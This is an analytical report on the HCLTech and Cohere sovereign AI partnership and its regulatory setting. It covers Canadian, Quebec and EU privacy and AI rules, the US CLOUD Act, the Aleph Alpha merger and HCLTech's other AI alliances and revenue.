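Neither guideline requires a Canadian supplier or forbids banks from processing data abroad. A bank that refuses to send loan files to an American model is therefore usually acting on its own judgement of the risk or a promise to its customers, and another bank could lawfully decide differently. This makes the market for sovereign AI in Canadian finance harder to predict than it would be under a ban. It also gives sellers an incentive to make the rules sound stricter than they are.

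The federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, takes a similar approach. A company remains responsible for personal information that it passes to a supplier for processing, and must use a contract or other means to ensure comparable protection. The company may send the information abroad, but the federal privacy commissioner expects it to tell customers that foreign authorities may be able to obtain their data.

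Quebec is stricter. The province overhauled its private-sector privacy act in 2021 through a reform known as Law 25. Since September 2023, the act has required companies to tell people when they use personal information to make a fully automated decision. On request, the company must explain which information it used and the main reasons and factors behind the decision. It must also let the person put their case to an employee who can review the decision. Lawyers disagree about how far the act applies to banks, which are under federal jurisdiction, but insurers operating in Quebec must follow it.

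If a Montreal insurer let an agent reject Anna's repair claim without human involvement, the insurer would have to tell her so and, if she asked, give its reasons. A language model can write a plausible explanation, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached the decision. The insurer could explain its decision much more reliably if conventional software applied the rules on fault and recorded which one it used. The duty does not apply if an adjuster makes the decision using the agent's draft. It is less clear whether it applies if the adjuster approves hundreds of drafts a day and almost never changes one.

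The Quebec act also regulates transfers out of the province, including to the rest of Canada. Before sending personal information to a data centre in Toronto, the Montreal insurer would have to assess how sensitive the information is, how it will be used and protected, and what law applies in Toronto. The insurer could send it only if the assessment found that it would be adequately protected, and only under a written agreement that reflected the findings. The same duty would probably apply if an HCLTech engineer in India could open the insurer's files remotely, even if the files stayed in Montreal. For the most serious offences, fines can reach C$25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

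### How the US CLOUD Act could reach the data

The CLOUD Act came out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American prosecutors obtained a warrant for them in 2013, Microsoft refused to comply, and an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. Congress passed the act in March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case. Providers of communication, storage and computing services must now respond to a valid order by handing over data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

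An order can therefore cover a Canadian customer's data only if an American court has jurisdiction over the provider and the provider controls the data. A court can have jurisdiction over a foreign company that does enough business in the United States. Prosecutors also need the usual legal basis, and to read the contents of someone's files they ordinarily need a warrant from a judge, based on evidence of a crime.

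A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order. The Act includes a specific ground for this when disclosure might break another country's law, but only if that country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the Act. Canada began negotiating one in 2022. Without one in force, a provider would have to rely on the general principle that courts weigh other countries' interests, which gives judges much more discretion.

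If a Canadian supplier ran its software in its own Canadian data centre and had no business in the United States, an American court would have little power over it. American prosecutors would normally have to ask the Canadian government for help under a treaty between the two countries, and a Canadian judge would be involved before anyone handed over the data.

Cohere can't count on this protection. It has a large office in San Francisco and has been trying to sell to the American public sector, including through a deal with a company that serves US government departments, according to The Logic. An American court would very probably find that it has jurisdiction over Cohere. If Cohere ran a bank's model for it, the order could cover whatever Cohere had kept, even if every machine were in Ontario and belonged to Cohere. The bank's best protection would be to make sure that no logs are stored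 and that the data is encrypted in a way Cohere can't undo.

If Cohere's software runs in an American company's data centre in Canada, prosecutors could seek data from two companies. CoreWeave's site in Cambridge has this kind of ownership, although the government says it is for developing and running Cohere's models and does not mention bank files. How much the data centre's owner could disclose depends on its access. A company that rents out locked space and electricity may control none of the data, while one that manages the machines may control a great deal, unless the customer has encrypted it and holds the keys. The US Department of Justice says the Act does not itself oblige providers to decrypt data. In 2017 it also advised prosecutors to ask a business directly for its data, where practical, before going to its cloud company.

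If the bank ran North and Command on its own machines in its own data centre, Cohere would hold little apart from the contract, billing records and usage reports. HCLTech could be more of a problem because it does a lot of business in the United States. If its engineers had permanent administrator access, prosecutors could argue that HCLTech controlled the bank's files. American courts disagree on whether control requires a legal right to documents or only the practical ability to get them. Limiting the engineers to short, supervised sessions would make the argument much harder to win.

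American courts may still be able to order the bank itself to produce records. In the 1980s, before the CLOUD Act, they ordered the Bank of Nova Scotia, which had an office in Miami, to produce records from its Caribbean branches. In 1984 an appeals court upheld fines of US$1.825 million against the bank for being slow to comply. Royal Bank of Canada, TD and BMO all have large American businesses today, so running a model on their own premises won't put their records beyond the reach of an American court. But the order would probably go to the bank, which would then know about it and could contest it, rather than to a supplier instructed to keep it secret. A Quebec insurer with no American business would gain more if it also kept its suppliers' engineers out of its files, because prosecutors would have no obvious company to serve with an order.

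## Germany: the merger with Aleph Alpha, and European rules

Cohere describes itself as a Canadian and German company. The German part of that description depends on a merger with the AI company Aleph Alpha, which the two companies had signed but apparently not completed by early December 2026.

### The merger so far

Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their deal on 24 April 2026 as a merger. Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha to be acquired by Cohere* (2026) called it an acquisition, and the terms suggest that Tech.eu was right. Cohere's shareholders were to get about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, according to a Handelsblatt report that Infinity Compliance repeated. According to a footnote in the press release, which an article on longform.social (2026) pointed out, only Aleph Alpha's shareholders had to approve the deal, as is normal when one company buys another.

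Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed a binding agreement on 16 September. Cohere plans headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, a research centre in Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office, and more than 1,000 employees in total. Ilhan Scheer, co-chief executive of Aleph Alpha, is to become Cohere's chief operating officer when the deal closes. Samuel Weinbach, an Aleph Alpha co-founder, is to become chief research officer, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026). These are important jobs for Aleph Alpha, the smaller partner. The significance of the Berlin headquarters is less clear because Cohere already has a co-headquarters in San Francisco.

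In September the deal was still "subject to final regulatory approvals", and BetaKit expected it to close later in the year. Neither company appears to have announced an approval or a closing since. In late October, Knauth (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, described Cohere as a Canadian-German company with a headquarters in Berlin, as if the merger were complete, but gave no closing date. A month later, in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* (2026), Knauth said only that the companies had agreed to combine.

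Cohere did not name the regulators. Germany's economics ministry is probably one, because it can review a non-EU buyer's purchase of a German company and block it or attach conditions. The ministry looks unlikely to block the merger. Karsten Wildberger, the federal digital minister, has said it will create "a global AI champion", and in November the finance ministry approved a small federal stake in Cohere.

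If the merger failed, the German half of the HCLTech partnership could still go ahead, because HCLTech's agreement is with Cohere. German customers can already install Cohere's software on their own machines, and HCLTech has engineers and clients in the country. A car-parts maker near Stuttgart that wants to search its manuals might notice no difference. But Cohere would lose the Heidelberg researchers, Aleph Alpha's contacts in government and most of its claim to be German, which would matter much more to a public body. A customer that signs before the merger closes would be wise to have any promise of German support staff written into its contract.

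### What Cohere is buying

Aleph Alpha, founded in 2019, was once Germany's main hope of competing with the best American models. In late 2023 it announced an investment of more than $500 million from large German companies and one of the country's richest people (Bergen, 2024). *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) puts its venture funding at only about $126 million. Much of the announced investment was research funding and expected orders, which a company can't simply spend on chips.

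In the summer of 2024 Aleph Alpha left that race and built its strategy around PhariaAI, which it called an "operating system" for AI. Customers use it to build and manage AI applications. Deutscher reports that the company now develops small language models for businesses and government agencies, writes tests for each customer's task and helps deploy the models.

Much of this is integration work, which HCLTech is also supposed to contribute to its partnership with Cohere. An insurer in Munich could therefore receive one offer from HCLTech and another from Cohere's German staff. The companies could divide the work, perhaps with Aleph Alpha's staff serving ministries and HCLTech serving insurers and factories, but they have not announced plans to do so.

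Aleph Alpha still trains some models. In October 2026 it released one called Kolibri, for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026). A public body that adopts Kolibri should ask how long the merged company will maintain it alongside Command.

Aleph Alpha's customer list is probably worth more to Cohere than its models. Pulse 2.0's *Cohere And Aleph Alpha* credits the German company with long-standing relationships in the European public sector. The state of Baden-Württemberg used its technology in F13, a writing assistant for civil servants. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* calls the German government's role as an "anchor customer" (an early buyer large enough to reassure others) the most significant part of the deal's structure. It argues that Cohere would have needed years to build such a relationship alone. This is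 plausible, but the relationship's value depends on how much the German government buys, and the Canadian government's contract for North was worth less than C$1 million.

Aleph Alpha's sales were tiny when it changed strategy. *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, puts its 2023 revenue at under €1 million. That figure predates PhariaAI, so it is a poor guide to the business today.

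The reported share split gives a rough idea of what Cohere is paying. Press reports in April valued the combined company at about $20 billion, so Aleph Alpha's 10% would be worth $2 billion. Cohere's revenue was $240 million in 2025. If the split reflected revenue alone, Aleph Alpha would need a ninth of that:

$240 million ÷ 9 ≈ $27 million a year

That is more than 20 times its 2023 revenue. Revenue may have grown that much since, but Cohere seems more likely to be paying largely for researchers, government contacts and a German identity. In the analyst's note *Cohere Acquires Aleph Alpha*, Patience (2026) found the reasoning behind the deal plausible but warned that the deal would need more than political goodwill to work.

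### Schwarz Group and STACKIT

In April, Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, pledged to invest €500 million in the combined company and lead its next financing round. The group led the round that Cohere announced in October, but Knauth's October report does not include the amount the group invested.

At the round's valuation of about €23.9 billion, €500 million would buy Schwarz 2.1% of Cohere. Schwarz should also get shares in exchange for its stake in Aleph Alpha. Ottawa plans to invest more than twice the €500 million, so Schwarz probably has more influence through its computers than through its votes.

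According to Pulse 2.0, the merged company will offer its sovereign product on STACKIT, a cloud service run by Schwarz Digits, the Schwarz Group's technology division. CFi.CN reports that Schwarz is building a data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips. The site is in Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin, and Schwarz expects to finish the first phase by the end of 2027.

This is far more capacity than the HCLTech partnership is likely to need. Command A+ can run on two H100 chips, so 100,000 similar chips could run 50,000 copies of it. That much capacity is useful for training new models or serving thousands of other customers. Schwarz still has to fill the building with chips, almost certainly American ones, and has not said how many Cohere may use.

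A German insurer that doesn't want to run its own machines could use STACKIT to keep its data in Germany, in data centres that belong to a German company. The data would not be completely beyond American law, because STACKIT's sister company Lidl has supermarkets in the United States. But prosecutors would struggle to show that an American grocery business controls files in a German cloud, and would have a much easier time with an American cloud company.

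Customers should consider Schwarz's own interests. Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* promises an alternative to dependence on "any single vendor or infrastructure stack", yet Schwarz would gain if customers depended on its own stack. Cohere's software also runs on other clouds, so customers can avoid that dependence if they keep the right to move. A supermarket chain that competes with Schwarz might prefer to start on another cloud.

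### What Germany gets for one euro

When the companies signed the merger agreement, Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". Some details emerged on 26 November. Knauth reports, from the news agency dpa, that the federal government wants to pay a symbolic one euro for a stake in Cohere that would carry extensive special rights. The digital ministry confirmed the plan and said it was also considering a larger investment.

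A one-euro stake in a company valued at €23.9 billion carries almost no voting power, so the German government's influence would depend on the special rights attached to it. Governments that hold such a "golden share" can often veto a sale of the company or a move of its headquarters. The German government has not published what its rights would be.

According to the ministry, Cohere would promise in return to help make Germany more competitive in AI and to secure jobs, research and investment there. These are reasonable aims for economic policy, but they don't directly address control over a customer's system. Cohere could keep all these promises and still end a hospital's licence or hand over logs under a court order.

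The promises to Germany, as quoted, also contain no numbers. The Canadian government can count whether Cohere has created 1,000 technical jobs by 2030, but the German government would have to argue about whether Cohere had "secured" jobs, unless the agreement itself is more precise. The two governments could also disagree with each other. If Cohere had to close a research team in Toronto or Heidelberg, each government could cite a promise, though Canada would have paid far more for its own.

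The safeguards could still be valuable. Even a good contract wouldn't let a German bank stop an American company from buying Cohere, but a government with a veto could. If the federal government has obtained a veto, it should say so, because many customers would care more about that veto than about jobs in Heidelberg.

### Whether a Canadian parent counts as sovereign

Neither German nor EU procurement law has a single definition of a sovereign supplier, so whether Cohere qualifies depends on what each buyer asks for. As a Canadian company, Cohere can bid for most large public contracts in the EU on equal terms, under Canada's trade agreement with the EU and the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement. A German city can't normally reject a bid just because the company is Canadian, but it can require that data stay in Germany or that the supplier resist foreign legal demands, if this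 is relevant to the contract. Governments have more freedom to exclude foreign companies from defence and security work.

The politics are also favourable. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) quotes Wildberger saying that closer cooperation strengthens "our technological sovereignty". He evidently thinks depending on Canada is compatible with sovereignty, or at least better than the alternatives. BetaKit counts Cohere and the French company Mistral as the only leading AI developers outside the United States and China, so a buyer that also excluded Canadian suppliers would have very little choice.

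Other projects use a stricter test. France and Germany are working with Mistral and the German software company SAP on AI for public administration, and the German digital ministry, BMDS, describes the project as open to "additional European providers". Cohere might qualify through Aleph Alpha, whose engineers and offices are in Germany, but it might not if "European" refers to who owns the company.

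The European Commission published a more detailed test in October 2025 for its own purchases of cloud services. It scores suppliers on eight aspects of sovereignty, including ownership and investment in the EU, exposure to foreign law, and the origin of components. The highest level requires complete EU control. A company with a Canadian parent would struggle to reach that level, even with its software on STACKIT, but could do well on the location of data and on the customer's ability to run the system. This approach seems better than a yes-or-no test because the buyer has to decide which kind of control it needs.

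Channel Post MEA's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha Join Forces to Deliver Secure, Customizable AI Solutions* carried an April statement in which Scheer described the merger as a counterweight for organisations that refuse to hand control of their AI "to a single provider or jurisdiction". Having two home countries makes it harder for either government to cut off customers in the other. It helps less with confidentiality, since a company with offices in Germany, Canada and the United States may have to answer to courts in all three.

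For most German insurers and manufacturers, Cohere's Canadian parent is probably a small disadvantage compared with Mistral and an advantage compared with an American developer. The parent's nationality matters least when the customer runs the software itself. A ministry with classified files has good reason to be stricter and would also have to consider HCLTech. India has not joined the WTO's procurement agreement, so an Indian bidder has weaker rights than a Canadian one. HCLTech could bid through a German subsidiary, but the buyer could still ask who employs the engineers with administrator access.

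### The AI Act's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" uses, most of which are listed in its Annex III. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, and does not mention claims. Anna's claim in Hamburg falls outside it both because it concerns car insurance and because nobody is setting a price. Claims under a private health policy also appear to fall outside it, since the insurer assesses and prices the risk when it sells the policy. That could change if the insurer used the system's findings from a claim to set someone's later premiums.

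The rules may differ for public health insurers, because the list has a separate entry for systems that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits, including health care. Germany's statutory health insurers are public bodies, so a system they used to decide whether to pay for Anna's physiotherapy could well be high-risk.

| Use of the system | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
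| Setting the price of a person's life insurance | Yes |
| Reviewing a car insurance claim | No |
| Reviewing a claim on a private health policy | Apparently not |
| Deciding on treatment for a statutory health insurer | Probably |
| Judging whether a person can repay a loan | Yes |
| Checking whether a company such as Hartley has kept to its loan terms | No |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, under an exception to the credit entry |
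| Searching pump manuals | No |
| Rating technicians by how quickly they finish repairs | Yes |

The provider of a high-risk system, normally the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, document it, and design it so that people can oversee it. The customer must assign competent people to that oversight and keep logs for at least six months. A bank that uses the system to assess people's credit, or an insurer that uses it to price their life or health policies, must also assess the effects on their fundamental rights beforehand.

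These roles can change after the sale. If an insurer bought North to search documents and then used it to price life policies, the insurer could become the provider and take on the heavier duties. HCLTech might be the provider of a claims system it sold under its own brand, even though Cohere trained the model. The contract should therefore define what the system is for and who is responsible for any change.

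Other parts of the Act already apply. An insurer that lets claimants talk to an AI agent must make sure they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Software that generates text must also mark it in a way that other software can detect, which probably explains why Cohere's EU vaults offer only watermarked text models. Developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training material since August 2025, with more time for older models. A German bank's reviewers can start from that summary, though it is much less useful than a full list.

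### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, affects claims review more than the AI Act does. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made entirely by a machine if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The main exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, allowed by national law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

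Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act makes an exception for insurance. An insurer may decide a claim automatically if it gives the claimant what they asked for. This also helps people like Anna, who are claiming from someone else's insurer and have no contract with it. The exception also lets insurers automatically apply binding fee schedules for medical treatment, but the claimant has a right to have an employee review the decision.

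If Anna claims €7,563 for her car and the system approves it in full, no employee has to be involved. If she instead claims the whole €9,000 estimate without having the car repaired, the system correctly deducts value-added tax and offers €7,563. Because this refuses part of her claim, the first exception no longer applies. The insurer would need her explicit consent or, more realistically, an employee to make the decision.

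The employee has to do more than click "approve". In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA that producing a score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it to decide whether to sign a contract. The same reasoning could apply to an adjuster who accepts nearly every draft from an AI system. An insurer could defend itself better if it kept records of how often adjusters changed the drafts and why.

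People can also ask how an automated decision was made. In February 2025 the court ruled that a company must explain, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied. As in Quebec, an insurer could meet this duty more reliably with a record of the rules its conventional software applied than with an explanation written by the model.

The GDPR also makes it easier to send personal data to Cohere's home country than to HCLTech's. The European Commission has recognised that Canada's privacy law for businesses gives adequate protection, so a German company can send personal data to Cohere in Canada without special transfer clauses. India has no such recognition, so if an HCLTech engineer in Noida could open Anna's medical certificates, the insurer would normally need standard contract clauses approved by the Commission and an assessment of whether Indian law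 would undermine them. Restricting access to staff in the EU may be simpler.

Section 203 of the German Criminal Code also makes it an offence for staff of life, health and accident insurers to disclose clients' secrets without authority. They may share what a service company needs for its work, but can be liable if they failed to bind the company to secrecy and it then disclosed the information. Private deployment makes compliance easier because fewer outsiders see the files.

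### Technology suppliers and the DORA regulation

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It aims to keep them working when their technology fails. Firms must keep a register of their technology contracts and report major incidents. They must send the first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. An insurer that relies on HCLTech and Cohere therefore needs both companies to report problems to it immediately, including at weekends.

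These duties still apply if the insurer runs Cohere's software on its own machines. The register includes software licences as well as cloud services, and for important functions it must also cover key subcontractors. DORA requires contracts to state where the supplier will process data and when the customer may terminate. If the system supports a "critical or important function", the customer also needs audit rights and a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service after the contract ends.

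Claims handling could easily qualify as such a function. The revocable licence that Cohere gives customers of its resale partners would then be a poor fit. A German insurer should insist on different terms, and HCLTech should expect to be asked for them.

DORA does not require firms to use a European supplier, but they must consider risks such as a foreign supplier's insolvency and whether they could enforce the contract abroad. European authorities also supervise the most important suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including AWS and HCLTech's Indian rival Tata Consultancy Services, but not HCLTech or Cohere.

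Checking old contracts against these rules is tedious, and Aleph Alpha has tried to automate it. When Deutsche Bank (2024) announced an investment in Aleph Alpha, it also said it was joining a pilot by Creance.ai, a joint venture between Aleph Alpha and PwC Germany. The pilot used AI to check contracts with technology suppliers against a new EU regulation. This is a sensible use of a language model because the documents are long, the required clauses are known and a lawyer can check each result. The announcement came at the start of the pilot, so it contains no results.

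DORA does not apply to manufacturers, but since December 2025 a German cybersecurity law has required many of the larger ones to manage risks from their suppliers. Manufacturers also have to protect their own secrets, because German law treats a design or process as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it confidential. A careless upload could therefore leak a design and weaken the company's legal position.

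A factory with a works council, the elected body that represents employees, will usually need the council's agreement too. Employers must negotiate with the council over technology that can monitor staff, and German courts interpret this broadly. North would very probably qualify because of its audit trails and usage limits. The council at the car-parts maker might let managers use logs to trace a wrong torque value but not to compare technicians. HCLTech would have to build that restriction into the system, and the negotiations could easily take longer than installing the software.

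## HCLTech's partnerships with other AI developers

HCLTech sells or plans to sell models from at least five AI developers, including Cohere. It has bought shares in one of the others and set up business units for two more, but it has not announced an investment in Cohere or a business unit for it.

| Developer | Date | Market | What HCLTech committed | Money, staff or shares | What stayed undisclosed |
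|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 2025 | Large companies worldwide | To build OpenAI's models into its platforms and give its own staff ChatGPT | Licences for its own staff | Value, exact length |
| Sarvam | June 2026 | India first, perhaps other countries later | To invest, and to sell Sarvam's models with its own services | $150 million for 10.46% of the shares | Sales targets |
| Google | Quarter to June 2026 | Not stated | To run a business unit for Gemini Enterprise | Dedicated staff | Value, number of staff |
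| Anthropic | October 2026 | Large companies worldwide | To run a business unit and a support centre, and to build Claude into its products | Dedicated staff | Value, number of staff, release dates |
| Cohere | November 2026 | Canada and Germany | To build products for three sectors | None announced | Value, customers, dates |

### Shares, staff and titles

HCLTech's largest commitment is to Sarvam, a company in Bengaluru that trains models for Indian languages. HCLTech's *Sarvam raises $234 million in first close of $300 million Series B* (2026) gives a valuation of $1.5 billion including the new money, which would make a $150 million stake exactly 10%. Free Press Journal's *HCLTech to acquire 10.46 per cent stake in Sarvam AI* takes its slightly higher figure from a regulatory filing. The likely explanation is that the valuation assumes a full round of $300 million, of which Sarvam had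 raised all but $66 million:

$150 million ÷ ($1,500 million − $66 million) ≈ 10.46%

If so, HCLTech's share will fall to 10% when Sarvam raises the rest.

Sarvam says its voice software handles more than 2 million interactions a day, and that it ran a renewal campaign covering 45 million policyholders for an insurer it did not name. It also collected data from 17 million farmers for India's agriculture ministry. No other developer in the table has published comparable figures alongside an HCLTech deal. But Sarvam did this work before HCLTech invested, so the figures don't show what HCLTech adds.

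HCLTech's stake in Sarvam also gives it a financial interest in a possible competitor to Cohere. In July 2026 an analyst asked whether HCLTech might offer Sarvam's inexpensive models to clients outside India. C Vijayakumar, HCLTech's chief executive, saw an opportunity but added that the model "need not be Sarvam" (*HCL Technologies Limited Q1 FY'27 Earnings Conference Call*, 2026). A Canadian insurer that asks HCLTech for a private model could therefore hear about both Cohere and Sarvam, and should know about the stake.

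As part of its Anthropic partnership, announced on 12 October (HCLTech, 2026), HCLTech plans to create the business unit and build Claude into software it sells under its own name. This software includes BigFix, which manages and updates computers, and AppScan, which looks for security flaws in code. HCLTech's AI Force platform will use Claude for IT support and for repairing code. Removing a model from several products is slower and more expensive than dropping a partner title. However, Gandharv notes that the companies gave no release schedule or prices for the products and attributed no revenue to the deal.

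Anthropic has made the same arrangement with Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), HCLTech's largest Indian rival. TCS became a "Global Premier Partner" in June and promised its own dedicated unit, according to Aditi's *TCS, Anthropic Forge Global AI Partnership* (2026). *TCS to empower 50,000 associates with Claude AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that TCS also plans to give 50,000 employees access to Claude. Even HCLTech's more substantial partnerships are therefore open to its competitors.

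The OpenAI deal is the oldest of the five and has had the most time to produce results. IT Brief Australia's *HCLTech, OpenAI launch AI partnership for global firms* describes a multi-year agreement covering work from first assessments to running finished systems, along with ChatGPT for a workforce of more than 223,000. When Vijayakumar reviewed HCLTech's partnerships a year later, his only news about OpenAI was that it had admitted HCLTech to a programme giving approved teams its more advanced cybersecurity tools. He named no customers and gave no revenue figures. Many clients may be using OpenAI's models through HCLTech without wanting publicity, but public evidence of results from the Cohere deal will probably take a while to appear.

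Based on the announced terms, HCLTech's deal with Cohere is most similar to its deal with OpenAI, but it covers only three sectors in two countries. The narrower scope could help, because HCLTech would need far fewer trained people than it would to serve every industry worldwide, and it would be easier to tell whether it had served those sectors.

### How big HCLTech's AI business is

HCLTech reports a category it calls "advanced AI revenue", which came to $219 million in the quarter to September 2026. Pawar (2026), in *HCLTech Q2 FY2027 Earnings*, puts the company's total revenue for the quarter at $3,724 million. The AI share was therefore:

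$219 million ÷ $3,724 million ≈ 5.9%

HCLTech has not attributed any of this advanced AI revenue to Cohere, and the quarter ended seven weeks before the two companies announced their partnership. At the September rate, advanced AI would bring in $876 million a year. If work on Cohere's products eventually earned $20 million a year, it would add about 2.3%.

The category has grown quickly. HCLTech first reported it for the quarter to September 2025, when it exceeded $100 million. For the December quarter, HCLTech reported $146 million, an increase of 19.9%, which implies about $122 million for the quarter before. Over the year to September 2026, AI revenue therefore rose by roughly $97 million while total revenue rose by about $80 million, so revenue from everything else fell slightly. Some of this shift may be relabelling, since most IT projects now include some AI and HCLTech decides what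 counts as "advanced".

Besides connecting language models to company files, the category also includes work on data centres and on cameras that inspect products in factories. In the June quarter, an unnamed technology company added more than $180 million of work on an AI data centre to an existing contract. That is more than HCLTech's entire advanced AI revenue for the quarter, though HCLTech will presumably earn it over a longer period. None of the three new AI contracts that HCLTech highlighted in October was described as sovereign AI.

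Two of HCLTech's Indian IT rivals, TCS and Infosys, report larger AI businesses. TCS puts its AI revenue at $3.1 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). Infosys says AI made up 10.5% of its $5.145 billion in revenue for the September quarter, or about $540 million. EconoTimes warns that the companies define their measures differently, so Infosys's reported AI revenue, two and a half times HCLTech's, may not reflect an equal difference in the amount of AI work.

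### Why HCLTech expects sovereign AI to grow

Vijayakumar told investors in July that "sovereign is not just governments". He said companies have realised that their data and know-how set them apart, and they don't want that value to end up in someone else's model. He expects them to settle on two tiers of models. The first is small models that run privately and that HCLTech trains further on the company's data. The second is the most capable models from outside developers, which employees reach through a gateway. The gateway is software that checks each request against the company's rules, removes confidential details, keeps a log and monitors the cost.

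He described the default as "zero trust", meaning that no data, prompt or context leaves the company. The second tier is an exception, because a question has to leave the company to reach an outside model. The gateway's redaction has the same limits as any other way of anonymising a loan file.

It isn't clear where Cohere fits into this plan. Command A+ can run privately, but it is a large model, with 218 billion parameters, and the licence Cohere offers customers of its resale partners forbids modifying the products. The open version of Command A+ does allow further training, and Cohere's search models are small. HCLTech may intend to use Cohere's software for search and agents and train a smaller model for specialised tasks. That would be consistent with the promise of "domain-adapted models" in the November announcement, but the companies have not explained that promise.

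HCLTech has a strong commercial reason to prefer private systems, because it can sell more services to a customer that wants its own trained model than to one that only needs help integrating an American model. Someone has to clean the data, train, test and run the customer's model, and repeat much of this when a better base model appears. Vijayakumar told analysts that this could become "another engineering services wave". He also acknowledged that AI is reducing demand for HCLTech's more traditional work, which means the company needs something new to sell. His forecast may still be right, but investors and customers should look for evidence from people who would not profit from it.

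The research firm Gartner expects 50% of cloud AI workloads to move to sovereign cloud services by 2029 because of geopolitics, up from 5% in 2025. Cognizant quoted this forecast when it announced its partnership with Domyn. The share would have to grow by about 78% a year, which seems very fast for cautious buyers such as banks and ministries. The forecast could still come true if "sovereign" includes the European services of American cloud companies, such as the AWS cloud in Brandenburg for which HCLTech is a launch partner. In that case, much of the growth might bypass Cohere.

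HCLTech's own spending is better evidence that it believes the argument. Besides the Sarvam stake, it plans to invest up to ₹3,500 crore (35 billion rupees, or about $370 million) in AI data centres, according to HCLTech (2026). Together, these equal about a quarter of HCLTech's free cash flow for the year to June 2026, although it will spread the data centre spending over several years. Vijayakumar said HCLTech already had some customer commitments for the first phase.

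The plan is modest by industry standards. HCLTech has talked of growing to 50 megawatts. An analyst on the July call estimated that this would cost nearly ₹30,000 crore, and Vijayakumar agreed that the figure was roughly right. At that price per megawatt, the first investment would pay for about 6 megawatts. Vijayakumar argued that small models need much less computing than the largest ones, and that HCLTech would earn its money from services, not from renting out space.

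Nearly all of this spending is aimed at India, where HCLTech's revenue grew 16.9% in the year to the June quarter. HCLTech's software division also launched a managed sovereign AI service there in February with the Indian company Sify (HCLSoftware, 2026). In Europe, HCLTech's revenue grew by only 0.1% over the same period. That figure covers all of HCLTech's European business, so it is weak evidence about demand for sovereign AI in Germany, but it may explain why HCLTech would welcome a new product to sell there.

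### Two similar alliances, and Cohere's other integrators

Cognizant's partnership with Domyn is the closest equivalent to the HCLTech deal. Both pair a large integrator with a developer that offers private deployment, and both target regulated industries. Cognizant has promised to adapt Domyn's models, build the agents, connect old databases and clean the data. Its territory includes Germany, Austria and Switzerland, so an insurer in Munich could receive competing offers from Cognizant and HCLTech.

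Domyn is Italian, which would help with a buyer that wants a European developer. But its integrator, Cognizant, is American, and a customer worried about American law would have at least as much reason to limit access for Cognizant's engineers as for HCLTech's. The insurer would be choosing between a European model with an American integrator and Cohere's Canadian model with HCLTech, an Indian integrator.

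In its alliance with Cohere, OpenText, which sells software that stores and organises companies' documents, will supply the data for Cohere's models and North to work on. OpenText says it has 120,000 enterprise clients. If an insurer already keeps its policies and letters in OpenText's software, a ready-made connection to North could remove some of the work that HCLTech would otherwise charge for. The insurer would still need someone to connect its claims and payment systems. TechNX reports that OpenText and Cohere expect to offer their product in 2027, starting with the public sector, which is not on HCLTech's initial list. HCLTech and Cohere have not given a launch year.

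Cohere does not appear to have published a list of its other preferred integrators. PwC, which formed an alliance with Cohere in October, does similar work and may be one of them. Telecompaper's *Bell, Cohere, Hypertec, Buzz HPC partner to boost sovereign AI* covers three more Canadian partners, but these supply infrastructure. Bell provides data centres and network connections, Buzz HPC provides computing, and Hypertec builds the hardware. A bank comparing offers should ask Cohere who else it has approved, since a second qualified integrator would give the bank a competing price and an alternative if the first proved unsatisfactory.

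The partners in these alliances do not appear to have named any customers for their joint products or published measured results. Vijayakumar said that HCLTech had deployed AI Force in 92 client accounts and completed more than 1,000 projects through its AI Labs. He also said that one client's productivity rose by 40%, but did not name the client, explain how it measured productivity or say whose model it used. The best-known users of North, Royal Bank of Canada and the federal innovation department, deal with Cohere directly. Cohere has therefore shown that it can win important customers itself, but has not yet shown that an integrator can win them or serve them well on its behalf.

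### Whether it helps that HCLTech works with everyone

A customer benefits from an integrator with many suppliers. If the Toronto bank found that Command struggled with complicated accounts, an integrator tied to Cohere would have a reason to keep adjusting the model, but HCLTech could add a stronger one, using engineers who already know the bank's systems. Infosys makes the same offer. *Infosys Q2 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) reports that Infosys's chief executive describes the company as an "ecosystem integrator" whose Topaz Fabric software helps clients move between open and closed models.

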